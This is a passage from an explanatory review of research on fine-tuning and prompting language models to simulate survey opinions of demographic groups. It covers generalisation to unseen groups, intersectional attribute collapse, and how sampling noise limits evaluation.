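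OpinionQA also does not test forecasting, because 12 of its 14 surveys are older than all the training surveys. More training data should help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78 percent of the total improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that a set 25 times larger would lower Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the floor.

### Which groups were new?

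Suh and colleagues then tested Llama-2-7B on 23 groups that had no training examples of their own, again using new OpinionQA questions. Each percentage is the share of a group's removable error that the training removed.

| Attribute | Groups in training | Results for unseen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age | None | 18–29: 54.8%; 30–49: 42.4%; 50–64: 37.7%; 65 and over: 43.8% |
| Region | Northeast, South | Midwest: 42.5%; West: 46.5% |
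| Education | Less than high school; college graduate or more | High school: 41.3%; some college: 40.5%; associate's degree: 45.5%; postgraduate: 42.6% |
| Income | Under $30,000; $100,000 or more | $30,000–50,000: 40.0%; $50,000–75,000: 39.6% |
| Ideology | Liberal, moderate, conservative | Very liberal: 51.4%; very conservative: 55.5% |
| Party | Democrat, Republican | Independent: 44.5%; something else: 51.0% |
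| Race | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian | Other: 27.5% |
| Religion | Protestant, Jewish, Hindu, Muslim, atheist | Roman Catholic: 37.1%; Orthodox: 29.8%; Buddhist: 40.5%; agnostic: 45.9%; nothing in particular: 45.4%; other: 45.7% |

The average is 43.1 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the 22 groups in the training data. The two weakest results are for people of "other" race and Orthodox Christians. Suh and colleagues suspect that people of "other" race are too diverse for a model to infer their views from those of the four racial groups in the training data. The human floor for Orthodox Christians is 0.083, among the highest of any group, so their result is probably weak because the survey figures are noisy.

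Most of these groups are new values of a familiar attribute, and only age is a new attribute. The four age groups averaged 44.7 percent, slightly above the 42.8 percent for the other 19, even though the model had no survey examples of how answers vary with age. Either the model had already learned enough about age in its original training, or most of the improvement has little to do with the group named in the prompt.

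To test whether the group label matters, Suh and colleagues gave the model one group's label and compared its prediction with another group's real answers. After training, the error was larger when the two groups were further apart in education or age, just as real groups' answers differ more. Before training, the errors did not follow this pattern. The trained model therefore uses even labels that it never saw in training. But SubPOP includes no flat baseline, so its results don't show how much of the gain would remain if the model predicted the same answers for everyone.

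People in the unseen groups were also in the training data, counted as members of other groups. For example, a 70-year-old Protestant in Texas who took a training survey counted toward the figures for Protestants and for the South, but not toward any figure for people over 65.

### New countries and new questions

Predicting a country's answers is harder when the training data includes nobody from that country. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same kind of loss to train seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. Their test countries were eight in Africa and eleven with medium GDP, and they used about 60 questions from a later part of the questionnaire as new questions.

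As a control, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with one chosen at random. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Test | Prompted only | Trained | Trained, random country in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.350 | 0.119 | 0.174 |
| Familiar questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.343 | 0.110 | 0.167 |
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.415 | 0.223 | 0.244 |
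| New questions, African countries | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.249 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.416 | 0.216 | 0.236 |

After training, the error on new questions was about twice the error on familiar ones. For new questions, it made no difference whether the country was also new. Some of the gap between new and familiar questions existed before training because the new questions were harder. In the African countries, the gap was 0.06 before training and 0.10 after. The Vicuna and Llama models all followed this pattern. For the three Qwen models, new questions were harder by Wasserstein distance but not consistently by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

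In the control, which used a random country in the prompt, the trained model kept 76 to 90 percent of its gain over the untrained one, so it had mostly learned how people anywhere tend to answer such questions. Giving the correct country reduced the error by a further 0.06 on familiar questions, but only by 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones. Cao and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less from country to country than people's do. They advise against using such simulations in place of surveys for now.

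A model needs different information for each kind of novelty. To predict Midwesterners' answers after training on the Northeast and the South, it only has to estimate how one more region differs from a national pattern it has already learned. For a new attribute, it must have learned from other sources which opinions go with that attribute. In a new country, the overall level of support may also differ, but on familiar questions the model can start from answers from 46 other countries. Neither study tested new combinations of familiar attributes, or groups within an unseen country.

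The easiest test is to predict the answers of new individuals from familiar groups. Suh, Moon and Chang (2025), in *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, predicted new people's exact answers to OpinionQA questions that others had already answered. The best fine-tuned language model was right 50.5 percent of the time, and a conventional classifier that used only demographics, with no text, was right 50.2 percent of the time. Such a classifier can't predict answers to new questions. On those, the best language model scored 51.8 percent using each person's earlier answers, while a small network that learns which answers go together scored 50.1 percent. The network still needed a language model to interpret the new question's wording.

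### Does the method work with other models?

The gains depend on which model developers start from. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, repeated Cao and colleagues' method with four other models, training on 730 questions from international surveys and testing on 1,191 others. The scores are Jensen–Shannon distances, where lower is better.

| Model | Prompted only | Trained |
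|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.217 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.406 | 0.314 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.394 | 0.539 |

Training made Qwen2.5-7B perform much worse than it did with a plain prompt. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method that needs no survey answers, so they had little reason to tune the training for each model. Their method, which averages predictions over many generated viewpoints, scored between 0.270 and 0.292 and beat the trained version of every model except Mistral-7B.

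Another approach trains the model on the differences between groups as well as on their answers. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) first train the model on the shares, then estimate how answers shift when a single attribute changes and train the model to reproduce that shift. With Llama 3 8B, this reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.230 to 0.207 on new questions, from 0.142 to 0.133 in new countries and from 0.227 to 0.217 when both were new. Huang and colleagues report similar gains for two Qwen models, but the baseline figures match those that Cao and colleagues published for different Qwen models.

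### Training on experiments

Researchers have also trained models on behavioural experiments, where a new study can differ from earlier ones in both its questions and what participants read beforehand. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million individual answers from 210 US experiments, training on 170 and testing on the other 40. Training reduced Qwen2.5-14B's Wasserstein distance from 0.205, about the same as predicting equal shares for every answer, to 0.151. GPT-4o scored 0.161 when prompted with five examples, and the human floor was 0.125.

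Within a study, training again helped less with new questions than with new conditions, the different texts or treatments that participants received. When Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on some of the conditions, its error on the remaining ones fell by 71 percent. When they held out some of the outcome questions instead, the error on those questions fell by 49 percent. They suggest that a model can learn how a treatment changes the answers to a question, but often misjudges the baseline answers to a new question.

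Training helped some groups more than others. In the test on new studies, the average error for demographic groups fell by 28.5 percent, but the gap between the most and least accurately predicted groups fell by only 10.6 percent, so the gap grew relative to the remaining error. Predictions of individuals also became less accurate, with Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy falling from 72.9 to 69.5 percent, even as the overall distributions improved.

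*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that Centaur, a model trained on 160 psychology experiments, accounts for anywhere from just under 10 percent to over 90 percent of the variation in human behaviour, depending on the task. *BehaviorBench* (2026) concludes that researchers still lack a systematic understanding of how well such models perform across tasks and populations.

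### Do newer models change the picture?

Two results from 2026 conflict on whether training preserves the variety of people's answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on individual answers to 15 World Values Survey questions from 12 countries, then tested it on six others. Accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, but the standard deviation of the simulated answers fell from 64 to 50 percent of the human one. For Nigeria it was 11 percent. Always choosing each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6 percent, so part of the gain may come from moving toward the most common answers.

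*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite with four models and three surveys. After about 3,000 training examples, the diversity of answers was within 10 percent of the human level in every case. The training method may explain the difference. Ziaei's model was trained to prefer one person's answer over the answer of someone with different demographics, which rewards picking a single best option. The four models in the 2026 paper were trained directly on human answers.

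*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports the broadest test of new questions. Imam trained a model on more than 12 million group results from about 40 European countries, and Imam's company sells simulations based on it. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how each group differs from it. This task is easier than SubPOP's because someone must already have measured or estimated the national result. It also allows a direct comparison with the flat baseline, which here is the national result. The table shows total variation distances.

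| Test | Flat baseline | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 278 new questions, almost all from familiar survey series | 0.0556 | 0.0449 |
| Social attitudes survey | 0.0795 | 0.0815 |
| Migration attitudes study | 0.0422 | 0.0508 |
| Transit passenger survey | 0.0573 | 0.0607 |
| Travel surveys | 0.101 | 0.108 |

On new questions from familiar series, the model's error was 19 percent lower than the flat baseline's. On the four other sources, the national figure for every group was at least as accurate as the model. Training had taught the model how groups differ in certain surveys, but that knowledge did not carry over to others.

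General-purpose models may now be better at this task than specially trained ones. Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the same information as the trained model, including the national result, along with a few examples. On a sample of 1,000 group results for new questions, their errors were 0.0369 and 0.0331, compared with 0.0468 for the trained model. The prompted models that lost to the flat baseline in earlier tests did not receive the overall result. Imam's trained model started from a much smaller open-weight model, so the Claude models' lead doesn't show that training has become useless. A fairer test would be to train one copy of a current model, prompt another, and score both on an unfamiliar survey.

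## Can a simulation represent people who belong to several groups at once?

Current simulations mostly fail to represent people who belong to several groups at once. In the largest test so far, a model given two attributes usually answered as if it had been given only one. Scoring a simulation on one attribute at a time can hide this problem. As an invented example, suppose a town is made up of four equally large groups, and a researcher simulates their support for a new library.

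| Group | Real support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|
| Young renters | 80% | 70% |
| Young homeowners | 60% | 70% |
| Older renters | 60% | 70% |
| Older homeowners | 40% | 30% |

The simulation is exactly right for young people (70 percent), older people (50 percent), renters (70 percent) and homeowners (50 percent), but it is off by 10 percentage points for every combination of age and housing status. Many tests, including the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, can't detect such errors because their prompts name only one attribute at a time.

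Small combined groups are also where simulation is most tempting, because surveys reach so few of their members. A single wave of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel includes only about 30 Black Republicans, according to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026). A language model can produce a thousand simulated ones for the price of the computing, but the shortage of real answers makes the simulation hard to check.

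### How far an attribute moves a group's answers

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested eight models on 15 waves of the Pew panel from 2017 to 2021. They described people by one, two or three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. For each question, the model divided 1,000 hypothetical people who fit the description among the answer options. The researchers compared the result with the real answers of every group that had at least 20 respondents. There were 31 groups defined by one attribute, 405 by two and 1,355 by three.

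They started by measuring how far belonging to a group moves people's answers away from those of the whole population. If $p_g$ is the set of answer shares in group $g$ and $p_{\text{pop}}$ the set for everyone, the movement is

$$s_g = p_g - p_{\text{pop}}$$

One question was about how much people worry about paying their bills. In the whole population, 34 percent answered "a lot", 40 percent "a little" and 26 percent "not at all". Among people with incomes of $100,000 or more, the shares were 12, 43 and 45 percent. The total variation distance between these two sets of answers is 22 percent, so 22 percent of the high-income group would have to change their answers to match the population. GPT-4o-mini shifted high earners' answers in roughly the right direction but 2.5 times too far, with a distance of 55 percent. For Hispanic respondents on a question about job worries, the real distance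 was 23 percent and the simulated distance was zero.

Averaged over all 15 waves, religion affected real people's answers most (8.8 percent), followed by race (8.0), party (7.1) and gender (3.9). GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the effects of party and gender, to 13.0 and 7.4 percent. Its averages for race and religion were close to the real ones, although the Hispanic example shows that an accurate average can include large errors for particular groups.

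### Do both attributes count?

Rennard and Xypolopoulos examined a model's errors to find out whether it uses both attributes in a prompt. For example, a model might make Republicans too worried about bills when the prompt names only their party, and make Black respondents too likely to answer "a little" when it names only their race. Its simulated Black Republicans should then show both errors if the model uses both attributes, but only the excess worry if it uses only party.

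Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the differences between simulated and real answer shares when the prompt names one attribute, and $e_{AB}$ the difference when it names both. The contest is between two predictions:

$$e_{AB} \approx e_A + e_B \qquad \text{or} \qquad e_{AB} \approx e_A \text{ or } e_B, \text{ whichever fits better}$$

The prediction with the higher cosine similarity to the actual error wins. This measure compares the pattern of errors across the answer options, regardless of their overall size.

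With GPT-4o-mini, a single attribute won 78.4 percent of the contests. This figure means little without calibration, because the single-attribute side gets two chances to fit. When the errors for the two attributes look alike, random variation in the model's output can also decide the winner. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore ran the same contest on artificial cases in which they knew the truth. They constructed the combined errors from either the full sum or one attribute alone, then added the random variation they had measured by running one wave four times. A single attribute won 40.3 percent of the contests when both attributes fully counted and 84.3 percent when only one did. On a scale from 0 for perfect addition to 1 for complete collapse onto one attribute, GPT-4o-mini's score is

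$$\frac{78.4 - 40.3}{84.3 - 40.3} = 0.87$$

Calibrating each model with its own random variation gave eight scores ranging from 0.83 to 0.95. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the experiment, scored 0.90 and 0.83, but their scores cover only two of the 15 waves.

GPT-4o-mini is also wrong about Americans as a whole, and this error appears in its answers for every group. Adding $e_A$ and $e_B$ counts it twice, which further biases the contest, so a fairer prediction subtracts it once. The table shows the original contest, the corrected one and one with three attributes. The percentages show how often a simpler explanation beat the full sum.

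| GPT-4o-mini | If all attributes counted | Observed | If only one counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 40.3% | 78.4% | 84.3% | 0.87 |
| Two attributes, corrected | 35.5% | 73.6% | 83.1% | 0.80 |
| Three attributes | 32.8% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 0.98 |

The corrected score is lower but still much closer to collapse than to addition. With three attributes, the simpler explanations include pairs of attributes, and a pair was often the best explanation. A persona with three attributes therefore usually behaves as if it had only one or two. The score does not distinguish a model that ignores an attribute from one that gives it very little weight.

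Addition is a fair standard only if the effects of real people's attributes add up, and the survey data suggest that they nearly do. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the contest using differences from the population average, which they could calculate for both people and models, and included only groups of at least 100 respondents. Among real people, the sum won 44.4 percent of the contests, compared with the 49.3 percent it would have won in a perfectly additive population with the same sample sizes. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum won 9.3 percent, compared with an attainable 29.7 percent. This is the best evidence for collapse, because the same rule applies to people and the model, and subtracting the model's own population average removes its general error.

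They also estimated the total weight of the two attributes, and got 1.83 for real people and about 1 for the models. This comparison is weaker because the models' figure is based on errors, and a large general error would pull it toward 1 even if both attributes counted.

Real combined groups also differ from the average by about as much as the sum of the differences for each attribute predicts. Groups therefore become more distinctive as more attributes define them. After correction for sampling error, the squared distance from the population was 2.5 times as large for groups defined by three attributes as for groups defined by one.

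Different prompts did not restore the missing attributes. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both attributes or to reason step by step left the single-attribute win rate at about 79 percent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same instructions raised it from 79.7 to 83.1 and 85.5 percent. Simulating one person at a time and reading the probabilities of the answer letters gave similar results to asking for counts. Reversing the order of the attributes usually did not change which one the model kept.

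### Which attributes drop out

If a model can use only one attribute, it should keep the one that affects real opinion more. The eight models did this in 53 to 58 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 52 percent expected by chance. In pooled results, the five models with full coverage kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than the human data warranted, religion 5.0 points less often, and gender 12.5 points more often. Even in the survey wave about racial issues, they kept race 11.4 points less often than warranted.

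With GPT-4o-mini, this mostly affected minorities. The model kept the labels Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish 19 to 23 percentage points less often than it should have, and the label White 16 points more often. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least, the cause is probably the text it learned from. Its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, already kept race 10.8 points too rarely.

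This tendency appears across many topics, but models do use race and religion on some questions. In the abortion experiment by Li and colleagues, adding religion to the persona changed GPT-4's most common answer. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, simulated the votes of ANES respondents in three US presidential elections, using profiles that gave race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted Black voters' support for the Democratic candidate to within 1 point. Without race in the profile, the prediction was 18.5 points too low. The profiles did not include party, which the model might have used instead of race.

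Removing gender from the profile had the opposite effect. It reduced the simulated gap between men and women from 3.6 times the real gap to 1.3 times. Adding an attribute can therefore make a simulation worse even when the model uses that attribute. However, *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which including more attributes made simulated answers more like human ones.

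### False findings among hundreds of combinations

A researcher who checks every combination will find some that look unusual by chance. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 738 tests would produce about 37 false findings. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of looking for intersectional bias adds many more.

Many audits flag a combination of attributes if a model's ratings for it are further from a reference group than its ratings for either attribute alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than the reference group on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects add up, Muslim women are 3 points higher on one scale and 4 on the other, which is a straight-line distance of 5 from the reference group. The audit would flag them because 5 is more than 3 or 4, even though the combination has no effect of its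 own.

Rahul and colleagues instead compare each combination of attributes with the sum of the attributes' separate effects. They fit a regression that gives each attribute value one fixed effect and includes no effects for combinations, then measure the gap between each combination's average answers and the regression's prediction. To see how large a gap chance can produce, they randomly flip the signs of the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted answers. This preserves the effects of individual attributes but cancels any effect of a combination. They repeat this 2,000 times and, after adjusting the gaps for group size, flag a combination only if its gap exceeds the largest gap in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

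They tried both methods on 150 artificial datasets that contained no combination effects. The common criterion, with its usual significance test, wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations, compared with 0.09 for the new method. When they added effects of known size, the new method found 84 percent of them, while the common criterion found 32 percent even with an improved significance test.

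They then applied the new method to 13 open-weight models. The models rated 10,000 invented Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. Each persona's description gave a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, religion and caste. On average, 22 of the 738 combinations per model (3.0 percent) showed an effect beyond the sum of the attributes' separate effects. The common criterion flagged 7.1 percent, and the two methods agreed on only about nine combinations per model.

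Gender identity combined with sexual orientation had the strongest effects in every model. For example, most models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted than expected from the two labels separately. Individual findings are less certain, because only about half of the flagged combinations reappeared in a fresh sample of personas, and the method produces more false positives when answers are whole numbers on a short scale, as they were here.

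Splitting people into smaller groups can also increase the measured error by chance. When Qi and colleagues split racial groups by gender, Claude's largest group error rose to between 14 and 18 points, depending on the election. They then shuffled the gender labels within each racial group to see how much error would come from small group size alone. The real split produced a larger error than the shuffled ones in 2012 and 2016, but not in 2020.

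Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that errors were highest for rare combinations such as Republican atheists, but after they corrected for the small number of respondents, rare combinations were no harder to simulate than common ones. This is a reason to doubt that models have special difficulty with unexpected combinations, as Shor and colleagues concluded about Black Republicans.

### Do the two results conflict?

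Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models do not add the effects of attributes together, while Rahul and colleagues find few departures from addition. These findings may not conflict, because the two studies add up different effects. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measure an attribute's effect when it is the only one in the prompt, whereas Rahul and colleagues measure its average effect in profiles that always contain five other attributes.

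Suppose a prompt that says only "young" raises simulated support for the library by 10 points, and so does one that says only "renter". In longer profiles, being young always adds 9 points and renting always adds 1, so young renters end up 10 points higher. Rennard and Xypolopoulos would call this collapse, because the combined effect equals that of one attribute alone instead of the expected 20. Rahul and colleagues would find no combination effect, because the 9 and 1 points in the longer profiles add up to 10.

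Attributes seem to lose much of their effect in longer profiles. Qi and colleagues found that with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the simulated gender gap in voting was 18.1 times the real one when the prompt gave only gender, and 3.6 times when it gave a full profile. Differences between racial groups fell from 3.1 times the real size to 1.1. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) added single traits to long profiles. In small base models, a trait kept only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had alone, although the length of the prompt may explain part of the drop.

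The studies also differ in their data and tests. Rahul and colleagues have no human answers, so their 3 percent measures how consistently models treat labels, not how accurately. A model that gave everyone the same answer would pass their test perfectly. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 about immigration, nearly every persona gave almost the same answer. The 3 percent also counts only effects large enough to detect. In a follow-up that changed only two labels per persona, 12 of the 13 models showed a clear combined effect of caste and class, which the main test had missed because the groups were too small.

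The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody has shown that both hold for the same answers. The method used by Rahul and colleagues should detect many combination effects if the attribute a model drops varies from one combination to the next, and few if the model always gives the same attribute little weight. A researcher could check this by applying the method to the simulated answers that Rennard and Xypolopoulos released.

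### The sum as a baseline

Because real groups are nearly additive, a researcher can predict a combined group's answers from human data on single attributes:

$$p_{AB} \approx p_A + p_B - p_{\text{pop}}$$

In the library example, 70 percent of young people, 70 percent of renters and 60 percent of the whole town support the proposal. The formula gives 70 + 70 − 60 = 80 percent for young renters, which is correct. The simulation predicted 70 percent. If the formula produces a negative share, the researcher sets it to zero and rescales the others.

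Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this rule on the pairs that GPT-4o-mini had simulated. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers.

| Prediction for pairs of attributes | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt with both attributes | 0.238 |
| Sum of GPT-4o-mini's single-attribute answers | 0.247 |
| Sum of real single-attribute answers | 0.062 |

The last figure somewhat understates the prediction error, because the people in a combined group also belong to the two larger groups used to predict it. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos made the prediction from half of the respondents and scored it on the other half, the error was 0.106. That is still less than half of GPT-4o-mini's error, even though smaller samples make the human figures noisier.

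The middle row shows that making GPT-4o-mini add its own answers would not improve its accuracy. Most of its error comes from getting single attributes wrong, so developers would have to correct those errors before combining attributes better could help much.

A test of combined groups should therefore include the additive prediction as a baseline for the simulation to beat. It is stricter than the flat baseline and often free, since pollsters routinely publish results by age, race or party. If a user has such tables for a question and the simulation does worse than the additive prediction, the user should use the additive prediction instead. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also recommend comparing the simulation with multilevel regression and post-stratification, the standard statistical method for estimating opinion in small groups from a larger survey.

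The additive prediction, like a regression fitted to human answers, needs survey data on the question it predicts. It therefore can't replace simulation on a question nobody has asked, but it can serve as a baseline in tests on held-out questions. A simulation that is less accurate than this baseline may still be useful, but the difference in error shows how much accuracy a modest survey would add.

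The evidence that attributes combine additively in real groups comes from closed questions in English that Pew asked one survey panel in one country between 2017 and 2021. It concerns the share of a group that picks each answer, and does not contradict accounts of intersectionality based on people's experiences. Attributes may combine differently elsewhere or on other kinds of question, but the Indian audit can't show whether they do, because it has no human answers.

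Simulations of combined groups also vary in accuracy outside the United States. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Before using the sum of separate group effects as a baseline, a pollster there would need to check that those effects add together in real answers.

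## How small can a group be before its human answers are too noisy to score against?

There is no fixed minimum. It depends on how large an error the test has to detect. On a single yes–no question, a researcher with answers from 20 real people can reliably detect a simulation's error only if it is about 31 percentage points or larger. With 400 people, the threshold falls to about 7 points. Researchers often can't tell smaller errors from chance variation in the sample.

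### Sampling error by group size

Suppose half of a town's young renters support a new library, and the council asks 20 of them. It may well find 8 or 12 supporters instead of 10, which would put support at 40 or 60 percent. To calculate how far such results typically stray, count each supporter as 1 and everyone else as 0. If the true share of supporters is $p$, the variance of one answer is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides that variance by $n$, and the standard error is its square root:

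$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table uses a $p$ of 50 percent, which gives the largest standard error. The last column shows how large a simulation's error must be for a conventional significance test to detect it 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Respondents in the group | Standard error (points) | 95% margin of error | Detectable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | ±21.9 | 31 |
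| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 14 |
| 400 | 2.5 | ±4.9 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 4.4 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many respondents.

These figures assume a simple random sample in which everyone counts equally. In practice, pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that respond less often. The result then depends more heavily on fewer people, which makes it noisier. Pollsters usually estimate the loss with an approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) sets out. If $CV(w)$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, the design effect and the effective sample size are

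$$D_{\text{eff}} = 1 + CV(w)^2 \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D_{\text{eff}}}$$

For example, if half of 100 respondents count three times as much as the other half, the design effect is 1.25, and the sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 80.

Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of error of 7.1 points for the 299 women aged 18 to 29 in a survey of 5,511 US adults. A simple random sample of 299 would have a margin of 5.7 points. The design effect is therefore about 1.6, so the 299 women give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 190.

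The loss can be much greater when a survey corrects for many attributes at once. In *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), a series of international surveys with about 1,000 respondents each had an average effective sample size of only 189 after weighting by country, gender and age. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, as *balance* (2023) points out, so the true loss varies from question to question.

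### Noise in the 2024 experiment

The same reasoning shows how much of the error that Simmons and Savinov measured could be noise. At the higher of the two cell counts in their paper, 570, each cell's average rating comes from about 7.7 people. If ratings within a cell have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of a cell's average is 25 divided by the square root of 7.7, or 9.0 points. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard errors, so a model that predicted every cell's true average exactly would still have a mean absolute error of about 7 points.

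The spread of 25 points is an assumption, but other data suggest it is only slightly high. Bisbee and colleagues' figures for the same election survey imply a spread of about 20. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the other side had standard deviations of 22.8 and 24.4. People in one cell share five other attributes as well as a party, so their ratings probably vary a little less. Simmons and Savinov's lower figure of 220 cells would also reduce the noise.

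| Number of cells | People per cell | Error from noise, spread of 20 | Error from noise, spread of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| 220 | 20 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

These figures are probably too low because they assume all cells are the same size. Small cells add more noise than large cells remove, and a cell with a single respondent would have an expected error of about 20 points.

Noise could also explain part of the gap between racial groups. About three quarters of the respondents were non-Hispanic white, and Black and Hispanic respondents made up about an eighth each. If each of the three groups filled a third of the 570 cells, a cell of white respondents would contain about 17 people and a cell of Black respondents about 3. With a spread of 25, noise alone would produce an error of 4.8 points for white respondents and 11.7 for Black respondents. The actual difference in noise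 is probably smaller, because a smaller group tends to fill fewer cells.

### What noise does to comparisons

Noise in the human answers makes a simulation look worse for small groups even when it is equally wrong about all of them. Suppose a simulated average is 5 points too high for two groups, one with 100 real respondents and one with 8. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured absolute error will average 5.0 points for the larger group and 8.2 for the smaller one.

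Noise in the human answers also makes differences between simulations look smaller. In the cell of 8, the expected error would be 7.1 points for a perfect simulation and 11.1 for one that is off by 10 points. Their scores would therefore differ by only 4 points on average.

A third effect is that chance exaggerates the differences between groups when only a few people represent each one. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) split each society's respondents into two halves, compared the halves' average ratings, and found that about a fifth of the variance between societies was sampling noise. A simulation that reproduced every society's true average would therefore seem to understate the differences. To avoid this, the study also measured the real variation by the covariance between the halves, which keeps only the differences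 that appear in both. Noise of this size could explain a little of the flattening that Wang and colleagues found, but not simulated differences only a fifth as large as the real ones.

### Estimating the noise floor

The noise floor is the error that a second sample of real people from the same group would show. Researchers can calculate it or estimate it from the survey itself.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos derive a formula for a closely related quantity, the total variation distance that a perfect simulation would be expected to score against $n$ real respondents. If $p_i$ is the true share choosing option $i$,

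$$E[\mathrm{TV}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\,\sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For a question with four equally popular options, the formula gives about 0.15 with 20 respondents and 0.07 with 100. Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked the formula by drawing artificial samples and found it accurate to within 4 percent even for groups of 20.

The split-half method estimates this noise without a formula. A researcher randomly divides a group's respondents into two halves, measures the distance between the halves' answers, and repeats this with new random splits. The result includes the effects of weighting, but it is about twice the error of a perfect simulation. Each half has half as many people, which multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{2}$, and both halves are noisy, which multiplies it by $\sqrt{2}$ again. For the four-option question and a group of 100, a perfect simulation would score 0.07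 against the group, a second sample of 100 people would score 0.10, and the two halves would differ by 0.14. Studies that report a "human floor" can therefore mean different things by the term.

In the Pew data, the halves differed by 0.079 on average for groups defined by one attribute, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. Even a perfect simulation would have had errors about half as large, or roughly 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07. GPT-4o-mini's errors were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269, so noise explains only a small part of them.

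Resampling the respondents, as Wang and colleagues did, shows how uncertain a score is. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) also kept every country and age group at its original size in each new sample, and kept each person's answer with their survey weight. In a very small group, the resulting interval for the error is wide enough to include zero even for many bad simulations, so an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the simulation is accurate.

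A simulation can legitimately match human answers better than two halves of the human sample match each other, because its predictions need not contain sampling noise. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents in half 1,000 times and checked whether both halves ranked the questions in the same order. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 when questions were ranked by average answer, but only 0.35 when they were ranked by ideology. A model fine-tuned on data from two years earlier reached 0.47 on the ideology ranking. By the study's correction formula, even a noise-free prediction could reach a correlation of only about 0.72 with the full sample on that ranking. The same respondents therefore provide a reliable reference for average answers but a weak one for ideology. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) similarly used split halves to find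 the best score a simulation could be expected to reach when tested on how answers correlate with one another.

Subtracting the expected noise from the measured error usually removes too much. In the cell of 8 people, the simulation that was off by 10 points had a measured error of 11.1, and subtracting the 7.1 points of expected noise would leave only 4. A researcher can instead subtract the variance of the noise from the squared error, because independent noise adds exactly that amount to the true squared error.

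Noisy human answers from small groups complicate Rennard and Xypolopoulos's finding that rare combinations are no harder to simulate than common ones. Their average error for Republican atheists was 0.277, of which they attribute 0.099 to noise. The remaining 0.178 is below the average error for typical profiles. Since subtracting noise lowers the error most for the smallest groups, it could have hidden a real difficulty in simulating them. But the finding is more credible because they also found no relationship between rarity and error among groups of at least 100 people, without subtracting noise.

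### Ways to reduce the noise, and what they cost

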